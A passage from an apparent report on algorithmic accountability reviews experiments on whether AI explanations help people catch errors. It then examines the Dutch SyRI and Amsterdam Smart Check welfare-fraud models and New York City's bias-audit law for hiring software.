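Short explanations can also lead people to accept mistakes, so overload cannot be the whole problem. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted a weakness in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, which was that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

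Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

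People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer judged 88% correctly, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to improve people's answers when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance.

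The Amazon reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's choice there improved accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of its mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, and the researchers think participants may have learned to distrust it. The researchers also showed people arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not tell them which answer was right.

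### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

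People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). This second effect was −0.25 in experiments that included explanations and −0.21 in those that didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. But the experiments being compared had different tasks and participants, so the comparison cannot rule out that a particular kind of explanation helps in a particular job.

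Performance depended far more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, a reviewer's skill may matter more than the explanation the reviewer is shown.

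### Explanations written by language models

Nearly all of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. A language model usually gives fluent reasons for an answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and gave them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers controlled whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

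Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a comparable test with 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Participants decided whether asking prices were reasonable, using advice and explanations generated by GPT-5.1. The researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data.

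| Information added to the AI's answer | People who followed right answers | People who followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% |

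People in Kim's experiment followed wrong answers so often because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong. In both experiments, explanations made people follow right answers more often but did not measurably help them reject wrong ones. In the car experiment, the increase in following wrong answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

Explanations nevertheless made people's decisions about cars significantly more accurate overall. Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and an explanation makes people follow its advice more often by the same amount *d*, whether it is right or wrong. They gain *p* × *d* correct decisions and lose (1 − *p*) × *d*, so their accuracy changes by

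(2*p* − 1) × *d*.

If an AI is right 75% of the time, following it 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 5 points. In the car experiment, accuracy rose by about that much, from 61.8% among people who saw only the advice to 66.9% among those who also saw explanations and separate verdicts. But the second group rejected only 35% of wrong advice, compared with 44% in the first, and both groups were less accurate than the AI. As AI systems become more accurate, persuasive explanations will raise average accuracy even more without making people better at catching the remaining errors.

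The separate verdicts had their effect when the one based on the photographs agreed with the one based on the technical data, which people took as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. The result shows how strongly people respond to visible agreement, but it does not prove that they are wrong to do so, since agreement may be a useful sign in a real system.

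Some errors in an explanation are also much harder to notice than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. About 69% reported one when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it included an invented detail, but only 39% when a crucial step was missing. When the reasoning had no errors, 15.5% still reported one. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. Omissions are the most worrying of these errors for someone refused credit, because the applicant cannot easily tell that an otherwise accurate explanation leaves out a decisive factor.

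### Experts, evidence and feedback

There is only weak evidence that explanations work better for experts, though it is reasonable to object that most of these participants were amateurs. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same average result, −0.23, in experiments with and without experts, but they did not examine separately whether explanations help experts. Mishra and colleagues cite work on medical imaging in which more detailed AI output was most useful to less experienced people. Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which explanations misled professional data scientists into trusting models too much.

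The reply that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check has better support. Earlier research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that making verification more worthwhile can reduce over-reliance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Comparing the two numbers shows that the share is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

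Links to sources also reduced over-reliance, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Adding an explanation largely cancelled the benefit of the sources. When Theta gave both, people accepted 76.9% of its wrong answers, almost as many as when it gave neither.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made an AI's verdicts easier to check by putting the documents behind them one click away. Their 208 participants, who were checking factual claims, found this evidence more useful than anything else on the screen, whether or not the AI was right. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed. All participants could open the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much having them improved decisions.

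People might also learn from experience which explanations to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People given explanations but no such feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30) but not clearly different from zero.

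No study in the collection randomly varied feedback, so something else about those experiments may account for the difference. The results of Bansal and colleagues suggest caution, because their participants learned the right answer after every case and beat both the AI and unaided people with or without explanations. Feedback also has limits with chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied less on a bad adviser after feedback, but their reliance fell to around chance level only when they were already very confident in their own answer and had seen the model fail consistently.

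### Contesting and debugging

Transparency can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that someone who can read a model can check whether it uses a forbidden criterion such as race, and can predict which cases it will get wrong. They made such a prediction themselves when they saw the large weight on bathrooms and invented an apartment that the model would misprice. Participants who could see the same weight were less likely to correct the error than those who could not. But the researchers were looking for a flaw and had time to find one, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. This suggests that a formula may be more useful to an auditor than to a clerk, although the experiments did not compare the two jobs.

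The experiments also provide no direct evidence about whether explanations lead to more successful appeals, because no participant challenged a decision about themselves. A refused borrower may know things that the lender's reviewer does not, such as whether she missed a payment. The participants' success in predicting the two-fact model is an encouraging sign that people like her could understand a simple model well enough to dispute its output.

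### From the laboratory to the office

When two groups in a laboratory experiment see the same predictions and only one sees the formula, any difference in their answers must come from the formula or from chance. The apartment experiments therefore show that seeing a model's workings does not always help people correct it, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a loan officer or a doctor will miss an error.

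The experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed typically consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. A loan officer may use the same system for years, and may phone the applicant, look up old records or ask a colleague. She may also have a long queue and a manager who questions every departure from the model's advice. Errors are common in experiments because researchers need enough of them to measure, while a reviewer at work might go through hundreds of correct files before finding a wrong one.

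The feedback that experiments lack may also be missing at work. A lender finds out when an accepted borrower fails to repay, but usually doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Its staff can therefore learn to spot mistaken approvals while remaining unaware of mistaken refusals.

Judging human review by average accuracy can also undervalue it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a few rare errors in radiology or bail decisions may be extremely harmful, and that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile if that person prevents some of them. An employer could test this by adding files with known errors to the reviewers' queue, showing explanations to only some reviewers, and counting how many of the errors each group catches.

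## Dutch welfare-fraud detection: a secret system and an open one

People picked out for investigation by a fraud-detection model may never learn that a model was involved, whereas a customer who is refused credit at least knows that somebody decided against her. Dutch authorities built two such models for welfare benefits. The national government kept the workings of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) secret, and in 2020 a court struck down the law behind it. Amsterdam let outsiders examine its model, Smart Check, and abandoned it in 2023 after trying it on real applications.

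### How SyRI selected people

SyRI combined records that public bodies already held. Under a law in force since 2014, municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and labour inspectors could form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to run a project. The Hague District Court's judgment on that law, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 categories of data these bodies could supply, including work, housing, debts, pensions, health insurance and past sanctions. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

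In each project, a government data agency first replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes and ran the combined file through a "risk model". The model assigned points to a set of indicators, with more points for rarer ones. A person, company or address that reached a preset cut-off became a potential hit. The agency then decoded the hits and sent them to the labour inspectorate, where analysts decided which ones deserved investigation. For each of those, the minister issued a risk report, which could stay in a register for two years.

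The government announced every project in its official gazette. But the law did not require anyone to notify the people whose data went into SyRI, or even those about whom the minister had issued a report. They could ask to see any entry about them in the register, but they would first have had to suspect that one might exist.

### What the judges could not check

A coalition of civil liberties groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The state refused to disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in any particular project, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It did not show this information to the judges either.

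The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and looked for discrepancies. The Hague District Court said it could not assess whether this was correct. Based on what ministers had told parliament, the court was willing to assume that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, though the law would have allowed it.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and permits interference only where it is necessary in a democratic society. The judges agreed with the state on several points, including that fraud was costly enough to create a pressing need for action and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. The state lost because nobody could verify what it was doing. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it without knowing its basis, and people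 whose data had produced no report could not find out whether the state had been right to process that data. Even the judges could not see how the inspectorate had validated its indicators.

The judges also saw a danger of discrimination. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and with so much data the model might link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The analysts' review did not reassure the judges, because its method was secret too. The law failed because the judges could not tell from it whether the safeguards against discrimination were good enough. They made no finding that SyRI had discriminated.

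The ruling does not forbid every secret model. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model without "further legal safeguards to compensate" for it. No independent body reviewed a SyRI project before it began, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

### Who can game a fraud model?

Almost anyone who runs a fraud model can make the state's argument for secrecy, and it is sometimes a good one, depending on the indicator. Claimants cannot change some indicators, such as having received benefits before. With others, the easiest way to avoid suspicion is to obey the rules. One example from SyRI's legislative history was a claimant who had registered a bank account containing savings with the tax administration but not told the welfare office about it. A claimant who learns of this indicator can declare the account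 to the welfare office, which is what the government wants. She could also try to hide it from the tax administration, but then she risks a second penalty.

The argument is much stronger for facts that a cheat can easily change without stopping the fraud. Another example was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. Someone running an undeclared business could put the next van in a cousin's name. Exact thresholds are even easier to exploit. If a system adds points once a bank balance grows by €10,000, a cheat who knows the figure can stop at €9,500.

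A government could therefore publish most of its indicators and the evidence for them, but withhold the weights, the thresholds and the few indicators that are easy to evade. It could also investigate some claimants at random, so that even people who had worked out the model could not be sure of avoiding investigation.

Secrecy can harm people who have nothing to hide. In 2005, in a forerunner of SyRI called Waterproof, authorities used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. If a secret model treated low water use as a sign that a claimant lived elsewhere, publishing this indicator would lead a few cheats to run extra water. It would also allow a pensioner who showers at the swimming pool to explain her low use, and a statistician to ask how many people who live alone use that little water. If the indicator is poor, keeping it secret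 mainly makes the error harder to find and correct.

The risk that people will game a model does not justify withholding it from a judge or auditor who is bound to confidentiality. The EU Court of Justice took much the same approach to credit agencies' trade secrets.

### A feedback loop in numbers

The SyRI law provided for reassessment, but only inside the government. The bodies that received risk reports had to tell the minister what came of them, and the minister had to use those results to evaluate the model. The claimants feared that this feedback would mislead the government. If it looked for fraud only in areas with a bad reputation, it would find more there than elsewhere and regard the reputation as confirmed.

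Suppose that two districts, North and South, have the same number of claimants, and that 3% of claimants in each have made a serious error. The city can afford 1,000 investigations a year. Because North has a bad name, officials carry out 800 there and 200 in South. They find 800 × 0.03 = 24 cases in North and 200 × 0.03 = 6 in South. North now accounts for 80% of known cases, so an official who divides next year's investigations in proportion to known cases will again assign 800 to North. In general, if a share *s* of investigations takes place in North and the error rate *r* is the same in both districts, North's share of known cases is

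*s* × *r* / [*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *r*] = *s*.

The results will seem to justify whatever division the officials start with. If they then move 100 investigations each year to the district with more cases, South will have none left after two years.

To expose the mistake, people need to know the number of investigations as well as the number of fraudsters caught, because 24 out of 800 and 6 out of 200 are both 3%. Even the rates are misleading if investigators are stricter in North. If claimants in both districts behave alike but investigators record errors in 5% of files in North and 3% in South, a model trained on those files will rate claimants in North as higher risk. Someone has to re-examine the files to discover this.

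### Amsterdam's open model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications should go to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. A scandal broke that year over tens of thousands of parents whom the national government had wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, and Amsterdam wanted to avoid anything similar. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the model's main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since recipients must repay anything they should not have received. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

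In January 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the model's code, data and documents. It had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, and was surprised when the city complied immediately. It published its findings in 2025 with the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review. The MIT Technology Review article also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

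Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of interpretable model. Such a model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values:

total = starting value + *f*₁(assets) + *f*₂(number of addresses) + …

Some versions add terms for pairs of features. The model converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and Smart Check flagged every application above 0.56. An employee could therefore see how much each fact had contributed to the score. SyRI may have been just as easy to follow, if the state described it accurately, but outsiders could not examine it.

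Smart Check used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which raised the problem of the strict investigators in North. The city admitted that deciding which files had been worth investigating was partly subjective. More than half of the training files were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

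### Testing for bias and reweighting the data

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Figures published by Lighthouse Reports show that the first version was fair by some measures but not by others.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
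|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (17.68 / 13.70 = 1.29), and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. However, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant.

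No adjustment could have removed every difference. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the proportion of flags that are mistaken. For non-Dutch applicants, this was 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. If a model flags one group more often but wrongly flags the same share of both groups, a larger proportion of its flags must be mistaken in the group it flags less.

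The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training file counted. Suppose investigators had marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating, but only 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 marked non-Western files counts as 50/60 of a file and each of the other 40 as 50/40, the group counts as 50 marked files and 50 unmarked ones. Reversing the weights does the same for the Western group. Features that happen to reveal nationality are then less useful for predicting which files were marked.

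Amsterdam's weights nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 incoming applications through the model, this time with consequences for the applicants. The model flagged more people than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often than other applicants.

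Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the 0.56 threshold, which was too low for ordinary applications because so many of the training files had deserved investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it because there were so few applications, and the city had chosen its weights to correct errors in older data.

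Accounts of the pilot differ. In the Pulitzer Center version, a person reviewed every application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's results with theirs. If so, the city lost its best way to judge the model just when the results began to affect people.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that some parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with such a biased algorithm, an example of the anticipation of criticism that Bovens describes.

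### What the records made possible

City staff twice found bias in Smart Check by comparing the model's flags with recorded outcomes. The first comparison used the reinvestigated applications and led to the reweighting. The second used the pilot's outcomes and led to the decision to stop. The EU's AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems to do some monitoring of this kind.

Outsiders could then check the city's account, although data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual files. Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on the model before and after reweighting, returning only totals broken down by characteristics such as gender, age and citizenship. The results confirmed the biases the city had reported and revealed the treatment of parents. This method depends on trust, since the city could have supplied false numbers. The journalists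 saw no sign that it had, but they found that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

They published a year and a half after the pilot ended, so their findings cannot have caused the decision. Their request may still have influenced it, because officials knew from the beginning of 2023 that outsiders had the code.

Openness about the model led to much less scrutiny of the process it was meant to replace. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own test had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that stopping the project was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which he said had its own biases.

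### The clients who said no

The Participation Council represented the people Smart Check would assess, and its 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented the plan to them in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. In response to the members' comments, the city used fewer variables and dropped age, but the members still rejected the project. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot would have included around 48 fraudulent applications.

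The city argued that Smart Check was proportionate. Caseworkers already screened every application, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, so a better filter would have spared people trouble. Smart Check also looked for costly mistakes, not just fraud. But the members doubted that the city should be profiling applicants at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a similar objection with officials in 2023, questioning whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do next. Publishing more about the model does not address this objection, since the members had understood the plan well enough to improve it. De Koning thought the members would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system.

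Other benefit recipients seem to share their view. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

The Participation Council could question officials and pass judgement, but its judgement had no consequences. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead. Even the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. *Citizen panel*, published later on the city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, leaves out the conflict and says the Participation Council "provided valuable input" on an algorithm that the city eventually discontinued.

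The Participation Council no longer exists. The city council repealed the regulation that established it, on a proposal dated 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence of a link with Smart Check. Later rules provide for a new council of welfare clients and their organisations, which may give advice whether or not the city asks for it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

### The Dutch algorithm register

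Dutch authorities still use models to choose whom to check. NPD, a network of public service providers, calls automated risk selection essential. Since early 2022, citizens have been able to look up such models in a national algorithm register, where public bodies describe them in a standard form. An entry gives a model's purpose, the data it uses, the role of staff, the measures against risk, any impact assessments and a contact address.

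The entry for Smart Check, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data the model used, explains who made the final decision, and marks the algorithm as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot was stopped, it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. The city reached those findings before the pilot. The entry omits the pilot's results, which contradicted them, and so misleads readers who rely on it.

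The register grew from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by that September, according to a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The share of all government algorithms this represents can't be calculated without a total, but some ministries have counted their own. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in 2025 that the tax administration had 84 "impactful" algorithms, of which it had dealt with 39, producing 35 entries. The agency that pays childcare benefit was not due to follow until 2026. The education ministry, the Ministerie van OCW, was working towards July 2026.

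Published entries can have gaps as well. When the Municipality of Amsterdam last updated its entry for a face-comparison tool in September 2025, it classed the tool as impactful and in use but left the impact assessment field empty. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that the organisations most open about their algorithms are often in the public sector, and that smaller organisations lag behind because they lack staff.

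Public bodies have no general legal duty to register. In a September 2025 letter to parliament, the responsible state secretary said it was too early to introduce one. The state secretary also asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. The letter describes the register as meant mainly for citizens but increasingly useful to public bodies, supervisors and researchers, and gives no figures on how many people consult the register. Amsterdam used two of its own entries in a discussion evening with residents in April 2023. The journalists who examined Smart Check filed their request before the city had submitted the model to the register, and they needed code and outcome data that the register's entries do not contain.

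In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) use the cases of Rotterdam and Amsterdam to argue for a different kind of public record, "algoprudence", in which judgements about particular algorithms accumulate case by case, as in case law. A city planning a new fraud model could then read why others had accepted or rejected a similar one.

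## New York City's law on hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use certain software to hire or promote people must have it independently audited every year to check whether it treats groups differently. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but they don't have to publish the software's code, explain individual rejections or fix a tool that does badly in the audit.

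### What employers must do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, has defined the second condition narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

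Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test. The other gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and the test 30%. Only the first needs an audit, although both use the same scores to reject people. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply.

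Before using a covered tool, an employer needs an audit less than a year old from an auditor with no financial stake in the result. It must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request a different selection process. However, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the employer has to provide a different process only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

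Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but the law is unclear about whether violations are also counted separately for each tool, applicant or job advertisement.

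### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 27 of 150 women, the selection rates are 30% and 18%. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. If a tool only gives scores and the employer chooses the cut-off, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

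US federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which they generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. To reach 0.8, the women in the example would need a selection rate of 24%, or 36 advancing instead of 27. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and one person can change the result when the numbers are small. If a tool advances two of four men and one of four women, the ratio is 0.5, and advancing one more woman would raise it to 1.

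Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows 0.60 can post the figure and continue to use the tool. Other laws prohibit discrimination, and they require more than a low ratio to establish it. In New York State, according to Schwartz & Perry's *Key New York Employment Law Changes Workers Need*, a worker must first show that a neutral practice falls disproportionately on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. If Local Law 144 set a fixed minimum, the rule of thumb would decide whether a tool was discriminatory without that inquiry.

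According to Wright and colleagues, the law relies instead on job seekers being able to avoid employers with biased tools, and on employers choosing fairer tools for fear of losing applicants or facing a discrimination case. For this to work, people have to find and understand the audits.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched as a determined applicant would, for up to half an hour per employer, and the researchers checked their findings. After Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, had emailed the employers twice on the team's behalf, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers then advertising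 jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, or might give its scores too little weight for the law to apply. It may be waiting for an auditor, or it may send its notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. It may also have received an audit and hidden it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't have to report that decision. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It prevents researchers from counting the employers that should have complied and didn't.

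Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had kept them out of hiring for New York jobs to comply. The law therefore changed that company's behaviour, but nobody can say whether its applicants were better off, because no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human recruiters. It is also unknown whether people were better off after Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers.

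Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and some reported clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence, and losing a discrimination case can cost an employer far more than the city's fines. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers had withheld bad results, but their figures are what one would expect if employers had.

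The published reports were of little use to job seekers. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered by the law.

### Accountability without publication

Publishing the software's code as well would probably not have helped these applicants. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an organisation accountable. Reading the code may not reveal how a complicated program will behave, and it does not prove that the organisation used that program for a particular decision. They proposed that organisations test their software while designing it and use cryptography to prove that they applied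 the same rule to everyone.

An employer could convert its scoring program into a short string of characters, called a commitment, and publish the string before hiring begins. Nobody can reconstruct the program from the string, and the employer cannot in practice find a different program that matches it, so the employer cannot secretly change the program later. When the employer rejects a candidate, it gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed program produced her score from her data. She can check the proof without seeing the program. If a court doubts that the program is lawful, it can examine the program in private and confirm that it matches the commitment.

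The proof establishes only consistency, and an employer can consistently apply a discriminatory rule. Someone still has to test how the rule affects different groups, which requires data about the people it was applied to.

In 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica showed how much such data can reveal even when the formula is secret. It studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters requested public records of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and then checked who had reoffended within two years. Among those who had not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

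The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica's own figures supported this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with the higher ratings reoffended. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, which generally conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. Amsterdam faced a similar choice between measures when it tested Smart Check.

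ProPublica's analysis supports Kroll and colleagues in one respect, because outsiders could find a serious disparity and argue about its meaning without seeing the code. But the reporters depended on Florida's unusually open public records. A private employer's job applications are not public, so under Local Law 144 outsiders have to rely on the employer's auditor.

### What the auditors had to work with

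Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's systems and training data. The law places no duties on vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

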